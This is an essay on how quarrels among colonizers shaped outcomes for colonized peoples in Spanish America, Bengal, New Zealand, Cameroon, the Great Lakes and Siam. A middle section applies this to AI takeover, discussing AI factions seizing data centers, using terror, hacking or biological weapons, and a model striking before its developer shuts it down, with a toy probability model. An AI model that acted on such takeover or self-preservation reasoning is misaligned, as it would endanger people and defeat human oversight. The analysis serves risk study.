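Most of the fighting among the Spaniards was over who would receive the Indians' tribute. Men who had followed Almagro joined the king's side partly to avenge themselves on the Pizarros, and Gonzalo's soldiers wrote to ask him for the Indians of particular "traitors" who had died or fled. If the other side had won these feuds, the Indians would have owed tribute to different Spaniards. The conflict over the New Laws was also about how Spaniards could treat Indians, and there the reformers won something. The ban on enslaving Indians survived the repeal. In Guatemala, Alonso López de Cerrato, the new president of the royal court, enforced it from 1549 over the colonists' furious objections and freed large numbers of people. They still owed tribute, but their former owners could no longer sell them.

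### The East India Company: orders that arrive after the war

The encomenderos knew what the king wanted and refused to do it. Letters between London and Bengal took half a year, so Company servants in Bengal often acted before the directors, 24 men elected by the shareholders, could decide what they wanted.

The directors generally preferred trade to conquest, because soldiers were expensive and left less money for dividends. But in the 1680s, under the domineering Josiah Child, they chose to fight the Mughal emperor and lost badly. The Company's own employees had the most to gain from war. The Company could keep a junior clerk's salary to about five pounds a year because it let its employees trade within Asia on their own account.

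In 1756 the nawab of Bengal, the province's ruler, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta. The Company's council in Madras sent Robert Clive with a force to recover it. After retaking the town, Clive conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, defeated the nawab at Plassey in June 1757 and put Mir Jafar in his place. The directors had not ordered the overthrow of Bengal's government, and no order could have reached Clive in time to stop him. Mir Jafar rewarded him with about £234,000. A House of Commons committee later traced more than £2 million in such presents to British recipients in Bengal between 1757 and 1765.

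The servants' private trade led directly to a second war. The Mughal emperor had exempted the Company's own trade from customs duties in 1717. Servants used the Company's passes to avoid duty on their personal trade in salt, tobacco and betel nut inside Bengal, and Indian merchants, who had to pay it, could not compete. A later nawab, Mir Qasim, complained that he was losing his revenue and his authority. The Company's governor in Calcutta, Henry Vansittart, agreed with him that the British would pay a 9 percent duty. Vansittart's council, most of whose members were in the trade, rejected the agreement.

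Mir Qasim then abolished the duties for everybody. The council objected because Indian merchants could now trade on equal terms, and by the summer of 1763 the two sides were at war. In February 1764, more than six months into the fighting, the directors wrote to forbid private trade in these goods. The war continued until the Company's decisive victory at Buxar that October. The prohibition had little effect after the war either. Clive, back in Bengal as governor in 1765, organized the Company's senior servants into a society with a monopoly on the same three goods. The directors disallowed it, but its members went on trading until 1768.

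Until 1765, the Company's directors and employees wanted different things. If Clive had stopped at Calcutta, as a cautious director would have wished, the old nawab might have kept his throne. That year, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's land revenue. Shareholders voted themselves larger dividends, and the British government demanded £400,000 a year. Employees, shareholders and ministers were now competing for the same revenue, which came from Bengali farmers. Drought and famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people, by most estimates, yet Warren Hastings reported to the directors that collections for 1771 had exceeded those of 1768.

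Parliament tried to stop further conquest. Galbraith cites a 1784 act with a clause against aggression in India. Fourteen years later, Richard Wellesley arrived as governor-general and fought large wars against Mysore and the Marathas. Ministers who feared French influence supported him at first, but the debt appalled the Company's directors. Lord Cornwallis replaced him in 1805, under instructions to make peace, but died within three months of landing. His successors gave up some territory and alliances, but the Company kept most of what Wellesley had taken.

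Galbraith notes that governors-general, in turn, had trouble with aggressive subordinates. The politician Richard Cobden blamed a war with Burma on Commodore Lambert, who he said had disobeyed the governor-general. Cobden campaigned against such wars and wanted a culprit, so his account calls for some caution. Even so, orders from London had to pass through several men with their own plans before they could restrain anyone on a frontier.

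People in India therefore had good reason to care how far the Company's directors controlled its servants. More control would probably have prevented the war of 1763 in Bengal, but it would not have spared people there the Company's taxes after 1765, because by then the directors in London wanted the revenue too.

### New Zealand: protection until the settlers govern

In 1839 New Zealand had perhaps 80,000 or more Māori and about 2,000 Europeans. Three British organizations wanted three different futures for it.

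The Church Missionary Society, an evangelical Anglican body, had worked in New Zealand since 1814. Its secretary in London, Dandeson Coates, campaigned against colonization because he expected settlers to ruin both the Māori and the mission. The New Zealand Company, which followed the theories of Edward Gibbon Wakefield, wanted a planned colony. It meant to buy land cheaply from Māori and sell it to emigrants at a price high enough that laborers would have to work for wages for some years before they could buy farms. The Colonial Office, the government department in charge of the colonies, wanted to avoid the cost of another one. Its senior official, James Stephen, came from the same evangelical circles as the missionaries.

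The Company forced the government to act by sending a ship, the *Tory*, in May 1839 to buy land before officials could forbid such purchases. Its agent soon claimed about 20 million acres. Many of the sellers had no authority over the land, and few can have understood the deeds. That August the Colonial Secretary, Lord Normanby, instructed a naval officer, William Hobson, to obtain British sovereignty over New Zealand with the free consent of the Māori. Normanby acknowledged that the country belonged to the Māori and that a colony was likely to harm them, but wrote that British subjects were settling there anyway and somebody had to govern the settlers.

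Hobson presented a treaty to chiefs gathered at Waitangi in February 1840. The missionary Henry Williams had translated it into Māori overnight with his son. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English text, but in the Māori text they granted *kāwanatanga*, or government, and kept *te tino rangatiratanga*, the full authority of chiefs, over their lands, villages and treasures. More than 500 chiefs eventually signed, nearly all of them the Māori text, and many on the advice of missionaries they trusted. Both texts gave the Crown the first claim on any land that Māori wished to sell. Officials called this right *pre-emption* and treated it as a monopoly, and at the time it looked like a defense against the Company.

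The New Zealand Company and the British government clashed over authority and land in the 1840s. Company settlers on the site of Wellington set up their own council. Governor William Hobson called it treason and sent soldiers to end it. A government commissioner found serious faults in most of the Company's land purchases. In 1843 armed settlers from Nelson tried to arrest two chiefs, Te Rauparaha and Te Rangihaeata, who had stopped a survey of disputed land at Wairau. The fight that followed killed 22 settlers and several Māori. The next governor, Robert FitzRoy, ruled that the settlers had been in the wrong and took no action against the chiefs. But the Company had powerful friends in Parliament, and the government recalled FitzRoy in 1845. In 1846 a new Colonial Secretary, Earl Grey, ordered officials to treat land that Māori did not cultivate as the Crown's. Missionaries, the bishop and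 the chief justice protested, and Governor George Grey never carried out the order.

These groups had conflicting aims, and Māori kept land as a result. But pre-emption also let officials buy large areas of Māori land for very little, which they had stopped the Company from doing. In 1848 the government paid the Ngāi Tahu people £2,000 for more than a third of the South Island, and later failed to set aside adequate reserves for them. The missionaries also had a personal interest in land. Williams had bought 11,000 acres to provide for his children.

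The constitution of 1852 changed the balance among the British by giving the colony an elected parliament. Voters had to hold property as individuals, so most Māori, who held land in common, could not vote. John Darwin's *Victorian origins* describes New Zealand in those years as a dozen small colonies that communicated mainly by sea. By 1858 the settlers slightly outnumbered the Māori. The governor at first kept control of Māori affairs, then handed it over to settler ministers during the early 1860s.

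War had begun in the meantime. In 1860 the governor went ahead with a land purchase at Waitara, in Taranaki, from a minor chief, although the senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, had refused to sell. The missionary Octavius Hadfield protested without success, and fighting followed. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the center of a movement that had chosen a Māori king and opposed land sales. The settlers' parliament then passed a law to confiscate the land of "rebel" tribes. The government took more than three million acres, including land belonging to people who had not fought, and later returned part of it. The Colonial Secretary in London thought the law was too sweeping, but he let it stand and asked for moderation.

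Further laws ended pre-emption and set up a Native Land Court, which converted the common ownership of tribes into titles that named individuals could sell. By the early 1890s Māori held about a sixth of the country. The settlers had prevailed over the other colonizing groups. The Company had already collapsed in 1850, the missionaries had lost their influence, and the Colonial Office had largely stopped trying to use its own.

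### One structure, whatever the quarrels

This outcome fits the historian Patrick Wolfe's argument in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). He argues that where colonizers come to stay, their main motive is access to territory, so they work to end native societies as holders of land. He calls this the logic of elimination. Because settlers stay, he writes, "invasion is a structure not an event". Elimination can take the form of killing, but also of removing children from their families, religious conversion and turning native title into individual freeholds. The last of these fairly describes what the Native Land Court did.

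Wolfe explains the colonizers' quarrels as part of that structure. When American soldiers drove the Cherokee from their homes in 1838, looters followed so closely that some families looked back to see their houses on fire. Wolfe considers this "frontier rabble" the colonial state's principal means of expansion. They broke the rules, officials expressed regret, and the law later recognized the new boundary. He is equally skeptical of pre-emption, which he discusses in its American form. It stopped native peoples from selling land to anyone except the discovering power but did not protect their freedom to refuse. He quotes Harvey Rosenthal: "The American right to buy always superseded the Indian right not to sell."

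*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) offers a different argument for giving the quarrels less weight, based on Britain's wider empire. It argues that nineteenth-century Britain expanded through "informal empire", meaning influence without annexation, as much as through formal rule. If so, a minister who opposed a new colony and a governor who wanted one may have disagreed only about the cheapest way to get the same thing.

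Wolfe's thesis does not need a plan or a commander. He writes that settler colonialism "coordinates" many agencies, from the metropole to the frontier camp, but his examples require only that squatters expect officials to forgive them and that officials usually do. This would make the colonizers as predictable as the theatre crowd, but not a unified actor. The thesis also doesn't fit every colony. Wolfe (2013) later treats Spanish mining in the Andes as an exception, because the miners depended on native labor. Bengal is also a poor fit, because few Britons settled there and the Company lived off the people who farmed the land.

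A more serious problem is that Wolfe counts so many policies as elimination. If killing people and granting them citizenship are both evidence for the structure, it is hard to think of a policy that would be evidence against it. His emphasis on territory suggests a fairer measure, how much land native societies hold, and on what terms, under different groups of colonizers. If the colonizers' quarrels mattered, the amount should change lastingly when power passes from one group to another, whereas if Wolfe is right, a victory for the protectors should at most delay the loss of land.

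Officials in London reversed at least one conquest, and Galbraith cites the correspondence. After a war with the Xhosa in 1835, Benjamin D'Urban, the governor of the Cape Colony, annexed a large strip of their country. The Colonial Secretary, Lord Glenelg, replied that the colonists had provoked the war, and Britain gave the land up in 1836. This is evidence against the view that officials always approved what had already happened on the frontier. But in 1847 another governor, Harry Smith, annexed the same country again, and this time Britain kept it.

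The result was similar in New Zealand, though it took somewhat longer. Protection slowed the loss of land in the North Island for about two decades, then failed when the settlers took over the government. The outcome in 1890 fits Wolfe's structure, but a Māori farmer in 1850, still growing wheat on tribal land to sell to the settlers, had good reason to care which British faction was winning. These two readings conflict less than they seem to because they mostly concern different periods.

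Neither case isolates the effect of the quarrels, because the power of the colonized was changing too. J. Kēhaulani Kauanui warns in *A Structure, Not an Event* against studying settlers without the indigenous peoples they faced. In the 1840s Māori could have destroyed most of the British settlements, so governors had a reason for restraint that was unrelated to missionaries. By the 1860s the settlers outnumbered Māori and had imperial troops. The freeing of slaves in Guatemala is better evidence that a conflict of aims could matter by itself, since the slaves had no army to frighten the judge who released them. But his decision did not end the colonists' tribute or require any settler to give up a farm.

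## Rivals who race to conquer first

Las Casas and the encomenderos wanted different things for the same villages. Colonizers who want the same thing can also change what happens to its owners, because each has a reason to hurry. *Pre-emption* here means attacking before one is ready because a rival may take the prize first. (The Crown's first claim on Māori land was also called pre-emption, but is unrelated.) The target is a third party who may be threatening nobody, whereas in ordinary military usage a pre-emptive attack targets an enemy who seems about to attack.

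Suppose a captain has a 0.5 chance of taking a city today, or a 0.9 chance next year, when he will have more ships. If he has no rival, he waits. If there is an even chance that a rival will take the city first, waiting gives him only a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance, so he sails today. The city then faces a weaker attack, but the rival may attack it too.

### Cortés and the governor's army

Cortés's rival was Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, who had sent him. According to *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1994), the license for the voyage allowed Cortés to explore the coast and bring back captive Indians to look for gold in Cuba, but not to conquer or settle. Cortés instead marched inland, and bypassed Velázquez by sending treasure and a letter justifying his actions directly to the king. A rich new province was his best defense against a charge of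 rebellion, and he needed to conquer it before Velázquez could stop him.

Governor Velázquez responded by sending Pánfilo de Narváez, who landed in Mexico in April 1520, when Cortés was ruling Tenochtitlan through its captive emperor, Moctezuma. Narváez brought artillery and more than a thousand soldiers, according to Fitch (2004) in *The Narváez Expedition*. Cervera Obregón (2020) writes in *Cortés contra Narváez* that he had orders to capture Cortés and his men, though Velázquez would have preferred them dead. Cervera Obregón also warns that the sources for this episode sometimes contradict one another.

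Cortés and Narváez could have shared the country. Cortés sent gold and a message that there was plenty for everyone. Noticonquista (2020), a Mexican university's history site, recounts that some Spaniards agreed the land was big enough for both men, and that Narváez imprisoned one of them. A royal judge, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, had come with the fleet to prevent a fight, but Narváez forced him onto a ship back to Cuba. Another Noticonquista article (2020) says that expelling the judge helped Cortés, who was trying to convince the king that he was loyal.

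Cortés left a small garrison in the capital under Pedro de Alvarado and marched to the coast. In a letter to the king that appears in *Cortés Defeats Narváez* (Fitch, 2004), he says he attacked at night with 250 men on foot, trapped Narváez in a temple tower, set it on fire and lost only two men. He also says the defeated soldiers were delighted to learn the truth about their commander, but he was writing to win the king's approval. Fitch's simpler explanation is that most of the soldiers changed sides because Cortés promised them gold.

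Cortés gained most of an army several times the size of the force he had attacked with, along with its horses and weapons. But Narváez's arrival also led to his losing the capital. While Cortés was away, Alvarado's men massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés hurried back with the larger army, and on the night of June 30 the Aztecs drove him out and killed hundreds of Spaniards. Many of Narváez's former soldiers died that night, about a month after joining Cortés, so the extra men cannot by themselves explain why he won the following year.

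Narváez's fleet also brought smallpox. The earliest evidence is Ayllón's report of August 30, 1520. He had found very few natives left on Cozumel, where the fleet had stopped, and he blamed smallpox carried there by Indians from Cuba. Narváez also had many Cuban Indians with him, and Ayllón reported that they had infected people on the mainland and done great harm. Ayllón had good reason to resent Narváez, but he wrote before the epidemic reached the Aztec capital, so he could not have made up the story to explain the city's fall.

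Many chronicles instead blame an African slave in Narváez's party, as does a recent medical review, *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*. McCaa thinks the carrier's identity matters only for judging which sources to trust. Historians, including Francis Brooks, agree that the disease reached central Mexico with Narváez. Brooks argued that the epidemic was mild, but one conquistador testified about twenty years later that it had killed more than a quarter of the population. McCaa, who wrote his article to answer Brooks, thinks no precise figure is possible, but that the death rate was several times higher than in Europe and lower than one-half.

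The epidemic reached Tenochtitlan in September or October. By early December it had killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler whose forces had expelled Cortés, after eighty days on the throne. Brooks doubted that smallpox killed him, but native annals and several Spanish chroniclers say it did. One of these chroniclers was Bernal Díaz, a soldier in Cortés's army, whose account appears in Virginia Tech's *Smallpox in Mexico*. Díaz also describes smallpox killing lords who had sided with the Spaniards, including a leading Tlaxcalan. Even these deaths increased Cortés's influence, because he was asked to settle the lords' successions.

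Smallpox was already in Cuba, so some later ship would probably have carried it to Mexico anyway. The quarrel between Cortés and the governor affected when the disease arrived. It spread through the Aztec capital after the Aztecs had beaten the Spaniards and before Cortés came back to besiege them.

### Cameroon, July 1884

States also raced each other, often to get local rulers to sign treaties. In the early 1880s the Duala kings controlled trade at the mouth of the Wouri River, in what is now Cameroon, where they bought palm oil from the interior and sold it to Europeans. According to Bandah Panga's *Legal analysis of German colonisation based on non-compliance with the German-Cameroon pre-treaty*, they wrote to the British queen in 1879 and twice in 1881 to ask for her protection.

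The British were slow to respond. The consul for that coast, Edward Hewett, had gone home ill, and in March 1884 a member of Parliament asked why he had been away for nine months (Hansard). Meanwhile the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had given up his long opposition to colonies, partly because trading firms lobbied him.

A German consul, Emil Schulze, reached the Wouri on July 9. On July 11 a British naval officer, Captain Moore, asked the two leading kings, Bell and Akwa, to make no treaty until Hewett came. Bell wanted Hewett there within a week, perhaps because Bell had already made the Germans a conditional promise. German firms had given each king a voucher worth 1,120 kroo (a local unit of trade), or 22,400 marks. On July 12 both kings signed treaties with the firms' agents. Aitken's *Treaty of Protection with Chiefs of Cameroon Coast (1884)* calls the terms deliberately ambiguous.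 The Germans raised their flag on July 14, and Hewett arrived five days later.

Germany had very little force behind this claim. King's College London's *Togoland treaty* notes that Berlin had said it planned no administration or permanent military presence. Gustav Nachtigal, the German commissioner on the coast, had just claimed Togo as well, though he knew it lay outside the area he was authorized to visit.

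The hurry also gave the kings some bargaining power. Before signing the treaties, they had Schulze agree in writing that white traders would stay out of the interior, nobody would take the Duala's farmland, and there would be no customs duties. Bandah Panga thinks the Germans accepted such difficult terms because they wanted the treaties above all else. The German administration later systematically broke these conditions. Another Duala ruler, Lock Priso, had taken no payment, and AfricAvenir dates his letter of protest to August 28, about six weeks after the flag went up.

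Germany's early move in Cameroon was weak but not very risky, because neither the British nor the two kings fought it. Britain let the claim stand even before the Berlin Conference met that November to discuss rules for such claims. The Germans no longer needed to hurry, and they took years to conquer the interior. An AI faction could copy this only if its rivals would respect a claim it was too weak to defend.

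### AI factions that cannot afford to wait

The economist James Miller applied the idea of pre-emption to AI in an essay about Cortés. He thinks the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, and that Cortés attacked anyway because he wanted to conquer them before another European could. Similarly, a coalition of AI systems that expected competition from others might go to war with humanity before it could be sure of winning. Humans might therefore defeat the first AI systems that tried to conquer them.

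In Miller's example, several AI factions are growing stronger relative to humans, and each hopes to dominate eventually. Valuable human property such as data centers is lightly defended. The first faction to seize it would gain a large advantage over the others, but would also start a war with humans. Each faction therefore has to weigh the risk of starting that war too early against the risk that a rival seizes the property first.

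An AI system that was certain to win would not need human helpers, but a faction in a hurry might be able to win only with their support, and might strike sooner once it had it. Such a faction might keep its promises to its allies so that it would be known as a reliable friend. It might also use terror, even torture, to make other people submit, which a stronger attacker would not need to do. Haste could therefore make the war crueler, even though it gives humans a better chance of winning.

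The history only partly supports Miller's reading of Cortés. Cortés did take great risks early, but his main competitor was his own superior, who could have had him arrested. He might have hurried for that reason even if no other Spaniard had wanted Mexico. Miller concedes that in the long run the Aztecs had no realistic chance against a determined European effort, so defeating Cortés would probably only have delayed their defeat. He also acknowledges that the comparison assumes misaligned AI systems with differing interests, some of which expect to lose ground to others, and no sudden leap that puts one far ahead.

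Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a different reason for haste. In his interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, he describes AI systems that stay quiet while people build robots, factories and automated armies, and then stop obeying orders. But he also says that AI systems may compete over when takeover happens, and that some would want to act early "rather than be replaced by say further generations of AI". Others might fear that humans would discover them while they waited. Systems that act before the robots exist would have to rely on other means, such as hacking, biological weapons, or offers of technology to countries that have fallen behind.

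Two AI factions can be in this kind of race without existing at the same time. A developer with a single model creates a rival for it by training a replacement with different aims. The model might have a better chance of success if it could wait longer, but the developer will switch it off, so it has a reason to act before then. If it expects its successor to share its aims, most of that reason disappears.

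### The odds, with invented numbers

A simple model, made for this text with invented numbers, can illustrate how much humanity might gain from rivals' haste. Suppose a single coalition of AI systems can wait until its chance of takeover is 0.9, which leaves humanity a 0.1 chance of staying in control.

Now suppose there are *n* equally strong rivals, and each cares only about winning the prize for itself. If they all wait, each expects a 0.9/*n* chance of winning. A rival's chance of succeeding alone grows over time, and once it reaches 0.9/*n*, the rival strikes, because waiting offers no better chance. If the attempts are independent, humanity withstands them all with probability (1 − 0.9/*n*)^*n*.

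| Number of rivals | Chance at which each strikes | Chance that humanity withstands all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 0.41 |

Most of humanity's gain comes from adding the second rival. Two chances of 0.45 still add up to 0.90, but this sum counts twice the cases where both attempts would have worked, which have a probability of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20. One takeover is enough, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.70. Even with very many rivals, humanity is more likely to lose than to win.

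The results change greatly if the first attempt affects the second. With two rivals, the first fails with probability 0.55. If its failure puts humans on guard and halves the second attacker's chance of success to 0.225, humanity survives both with probability 0.55 × 0.775 = 0.43. If the failure leaves humans so weak that the second attacker's chance doubles to 0.90, humanity survives with probability 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055. Two rivals are more dangerous than a single patient coalition when the second attacker's chance exceeds about 0.82, as it does in this case.

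Humanity's odds could fall to 0.055 even if the first attack did no damage. Once one rival has failed, the other has no competitor left, so it can wait again until its chance of success is 0.90. The higher figure of 0.30 holds only if the second rival strikes soon after the first, or if humans use the warning to stop it from growing stronger. New AI systems might also pressure the remaining rival to act early.

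If a survivor can wait in this way, a rival also does better to let the other go first. The second attacker gets its opportunity with probability 0.55 and then wins with probability 0.90, so its overall chance of winning is 0.495, compared with 0.45 for striking first. Rivals who understood this would both hold back, and the early attack that Miller predicts might never come. Shulman similarly compares divided AI factions to lions with neighboring territories. A lion that fights one neighbor may be hurt or killed, which benefits the other neighbors.

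The conquest of Mexico took two attempts, the first of which failed, although Cortés led both. The Aztecs used the warning. Díaz writes that Cuitláhuac's successor, Cuauhtémoc, sent out garrisons, gave gold to local rulers and excused others from tribute to keep them away from the Spaniards. These measures should have lowered Cortés's chances, as in the version where the first failure halves the second attacker's chance. But smallpox had killed many of the city's leaders and soldiers, and more towns were siding with the Spaniards. Cortés probably had a better chance in 1521 than in 1520, which is closer to the version where the chance doubles.

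Narváez's defeat also helped a later attack, but in a way the model doesn't include. He fought Cortés and never attacked the Aztecs, so the Aztecs gained no experience from his failure, while Cortés gained his soldiers. An AI faction might likewise take over a beaten rival's computers, or even persuade the rival's systems to change sides. Cameroon provides no evidence about the effect of a failed attempt, because the first attempt there succeeded.

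One country's history is weak evidence for choosing between these versions, especially since no Spaniard planned the epidemic. A failed AI attack would probably make a second attempt harder, because the people who defeated it could inspect or shut down the remaining systems, whereas the Aztecs could do nothing about ships in Cuba. However, people might hesitate to shut down AI systems that had helped them win, or that they needed to repair the damage.

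The model's other assumptions are doubtful too. It assumes that every rival wants to take over, but humanity's odds would be better if some AI systems defended people instead. It treats the rivals as equally strong, but Cortés and Narváez were not. It also assumes that rivals know their chances, although Narváez was confident enough to refuse a deal and then lost to a much smaller force. Overconfident rivals would strike even earlier than the formula predicts, which would help humanity.

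The most important assumption may be that the rivals cannot make a deal. When two rivals rush, humanity gains an extra 0.20 and the rivals together lose the same amount, so both could do better by agreeing to wait and share the result. Cortés proposed sharing the gold of Mexico, but Narváez refused because he thought he could have all of it.

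## Who plays whom off against whom

In the spring of 1520, the captive emperor Moctezuma tried to benefit from the quarrel between Cortés and Narváez. Bernal Díaz writes that Moctezuma secretly sent gold and food to Narváez's camp, and that Narváez promised to free him and punish Cortés. Díaz fought for Cortés and had reason to make Narváez look like a traitor, but Moctezuma's plan was sensible. It failed because Cortés defeated Narváez within weeks.

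*Playing off* rivals means getting better terms from one because you could turn to another. Some peoples did this to European powers for decades. Europeans also did it to them, usually with more lasting results.

### The Haudenosaunee between France and Britain

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of five nations in what is now New York State: from east to west, the Mohawks, Oneidas, Onondagas, Cayugas and Senecas. In the 1690s they were losing a war against New France and its native allies. By English estimates, they had about half as many warriors in 1698 as in 1689. Their English allies made peace with France in 1697 and left them to fight alone.

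In the summer of 1701, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) made separate agreements with France and England. At Montreal, their delegates joined a peace between New France and nearly forty native nations, and promised to stay neutral in any future war between France and England. At Albany, other delegates gave the English king a deed to a huge hunting territory around the Great Lakes and asked him to protect it. They gave up little by signing the deed, because France's allies had already driven them out of most of that land.

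Both colonies had good reason to accept these terms. New York had about 18,000 colonists and New France about 15,000, so a confederacy with more than a thousand warriors could do serious damage to either. New York wanted furs and a barrier against French attack. The French wanted an end to raids on their farms, and they found it useful that the Haudenosaunee lived between France's western allies and the cheap English goods at Albany.

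The confederacy was not strictly neutral. In 1709 and 1711 many of its warriors joined British expeditions against Canada, but both turned back before reaching the enemy. The confederacy still avoided another ruinous war for half a century. In the 1720s it let the French build a post at Niagara and the British build one at Oswego, on the same lake, so traders had to compete and both governments kept giving presents. Peter Wraxall, who kept New York's records of Indian affairs, wrote in the 1750s that preserving the balance between the British and the French was the ruling principle of Indian politics.

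No one in the confederacy could impose such a policy, because the council at Onondaga worked by consensus and could not give orders to the member nations. Many Mohawks, who lived near Albany, favored the British, while many Senecas favored the French. Daniel Richter's *The Ordeal of the Longhouse* (1992) describes rival pro-English, pro-French and neutral leaders whose competition helped produce the balance. Each empire had friends in the confederacy and hoped to win more, so neither gave up on it.

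The balance broke down in the 1750s, when both empires moved into the Ohio valley and went to war. British ships cut off the supply of French trade goods, so French officers could no longer match British presents. In 1759 nearly a thousand Haudenosaunee warriors helped the British capture the French fort at Niagara, and Montreal surrendered the following year. The confederacy had helped remove the rival that gave it leverage, but it may have had no better choice, because it could have expected little from the winner if it had stayed neutral until the end. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, soon cut the presents because he no longer had to compete with French ones.

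Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes a wider version of this relationship among the Algonquian-speaking villages around the Great Lakes. White argues that the villagers and the French worked out shared customs because neither could force the other to obey. The villagers called the French governor their father, but they expected a father to give gifts and settle quarrels, not to issue orders. When a villager killed a Frenchman, French law demanded an execution, while local custom allowed the killer's people to compensate the victim's with gifts or captives. In practice they negotiated a mixture of both.

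Trade with the British strengthened the villages' position but did not guarantee them British military protection. In the late 1740s a Miami leader named Memeskia moved his followers to Pickawillany, in present-day Ohio, to trade with the British instead of the French. In 1752 about 240 warriors allied with France destroyed the town and killed him, and no British soldiers came to help.

White's history also suggests that rivalry was only one source of leverage. After France had gone, native nations went to war with the British in 1763, and the British then restored many of the presents. White dates the end of the middle ground to about 1815, by which time the United States had no serious rival in the region and no longer feared the native peoples there.

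### Siam between Britain and France

By the late 1880s Britain ruled Burma, to the west of Siam (now Thailand), and France ruled Cambodia and Vietnam, to the east. Siam's kings had tried to avoid depending on any single power. Siam signed a trade treaty with Britain in 1855 and soon made similar ones with France, the United States and others. In 1892 King Chulalongkorn chose a Belgian lawyer as his general adviser, and he hired other foreigners from several countries.

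In 1893 France demanded the land east of the Mekong, most of present-day Laos. Siam's ministers hoped for British support, but when French gunboats reached Bangkok, the British foreign secretary advised them to settle. Britain wanted trade with Bangkok and a buffer between its empire and France's, and it could keep both even if Siam lost Laos. Siam gave up the territory because it had no rival power willing to oppose France over it.

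In January 1896 Britain and France each promised not to send troops into the basin of the Chao Phraya River, Siam's central region, or seek exclusive privileges there, without the other's consent. The declaration, which Siam did not sign, protected the part of the country that neither power wanted the other to have, and left out the eastern provinces and the Malay states in the south.

Britain and France settled most of their remaining disputes in 1904, and then had less reason to compete for Siam's favor. Siam never became a colony, but it went on losing land. It gave the provinces of western Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909. In return, it gained more authority over foreign powers' Asian subjects in Siam, and Britain lent it money to build a railway.

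It is hard to tell how much of this Siam's diplomats achieved. Britain and France each wanted to keep the other out of the center, and they might have agreed to stay out whoever governed in Bangkok. The historian Thongchai Winichakul also points out in *Siam Mapped* (1994) that many local rulers in the lost territories had paid tribute to more than one overlord, and that Siam had been competing with France to control them. A small kingdom on the Mekong that had survived by paying tribute to two overlords could no longer do so once Siam and France drew a border.

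### Manco Inca's guests

The Spaniards in Peru were divided too. In 1533, Francisco Pizarro made Manco, a son of an earlier emperor, ruler of the Incas. After the Spaniards robbed and humiliated him, Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged them in Cuzco. The following spring, Pizarro's former partner Almagro returned from Chile and claimed the city for himself.

This was Manco's best opportunity, because the two Spanish factions were fairly evenly matched. He and Almagro exchanged messages about an alliance, but neither trusted the other. Almagro took Cuzco without him and recognized Manco's half-brother Paullu as Inca. Paullu supplied Almagro with Andean support, so Almagro no longer needed Manco.

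Manco withdrew to Vilcabamba, in the forested mountains to the northwest. After Almagro's followers lost their last battle in 1542, several fled to Manco, who sheltered them. They taught his people about Spanish horses and weapons. But when news came that a viceroy had arrived from Spain, the fugitives began to hope for a pardon. John Hemming recounts in *The Conquest of the Incas* (1970) that they stabbed Manco during a game of quoits, in front of his young son. He died a few days later, and his men killed the murderers before they could reach Cuzco.

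Manco had taken in a Spanish faction after it lost. His guests could not protect him from other Spaniards. They most wanted a safe return to Spanish society, which he could not give them, and killing him, the Crown's chief enemy in Peru, looked like a way to earn it.

### When playing off works

These cases suggest four conditions for a weaker people to play rivals off against each other. The rivals must be of similar strength in the place where they compete. Each must need something from the weaker people that it cannot easily seize. The weaker people must be able to switch from one rival to the other. They must also be united enough that a rival cannot get the same thing from one of them on better terms.

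Suppose two empires are bidding for an alliance with a weaker people. The alliance is worth 100 to one empire and 80 to the other, and the weaker people loses nothing by granting it. The first empire has to offer slightly more than 80, because the other would offer up to 80.

| Change in the situation | Roughly what the weaker people can get |
|---|---|
| None: both empires bid | 80 |
| The second empire grows weak and can offer only 20 | 20 |
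| The second empire leaves, or agrees with the first not to bid | 0 |
| Either empire can seize what it wants at a cost of 30 | 30 |
| Three villages can each supply the alliance, and each empire needs only one | 0 |

In the last row, the two empires need only two of the three villages between them. The village left out will lower its price to replace one of the others, and this continues until none of them can charge anything. Almagro could similarly choose between two potential Inca allies, Manco and Paullu. The row in which an empire leaves describes the position of the Haudenosaunee after 1760, except that the British still had a reason to pay them something because they had warriors.

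Weaker parties can be united without a single command. The Haudenosaunee nations benefited from disagreeing about which empire to favor, but it was essential that no nation helped an empire conquer the others. The rivals don't have to want the same thing either, since Britain and France each mainly needed to keep the other from controlling central Siam.

The Haudenosaunee and Siam could not preserve these conditions on their own. A people could negotiate skillfully and still lose its leverage if a battle in Canada or a conference in Europe ended the rivalry between colonial powers.

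### How Cortés found his army

Tlaxcala, a state east of Tenochtitlan, had resisted the Aztec empire for decades while Aztec armies surrounded it and cut off its trade. Its warriors fought Cortés in September 1519 before its leaders decided to join him. When the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan the next summer, Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed the survivors. Aztec envoys proposed an alliance against the Spaniards. The Tlaxcalan general Xicotencatl the Younger was in favor, but the other leaders refused. They knew what the Aztecs had done to them, while Cortés had a few hundred exhausted men and had promised them rewards.

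The Tlaxcalans saw themselves as playing the Spaniards off against the Aztecs. Allying with the Spaniards made sense if they were one more local power, and a small one. If the Tlaxcalans made a mistake, it was to underestimate how many other Spaniards would follow.

Other peoples joined for their own reasons. A disputed succession in Texcoco, one of the empire's three ruling cities, led Ixtlilxochitl, a prince who opposed the ruler there, to support Cortés. The estimates Kokotajlo used for the final assault on Tenochtitlan imply 80 to 200 allied warriors for each Spaniard. A comment on his talk puts the native share of the army at 98 percent, or about 50 for each Spaniard. No one made an accurate count, but the Spaniards were a tiny minority in all of these estimates.

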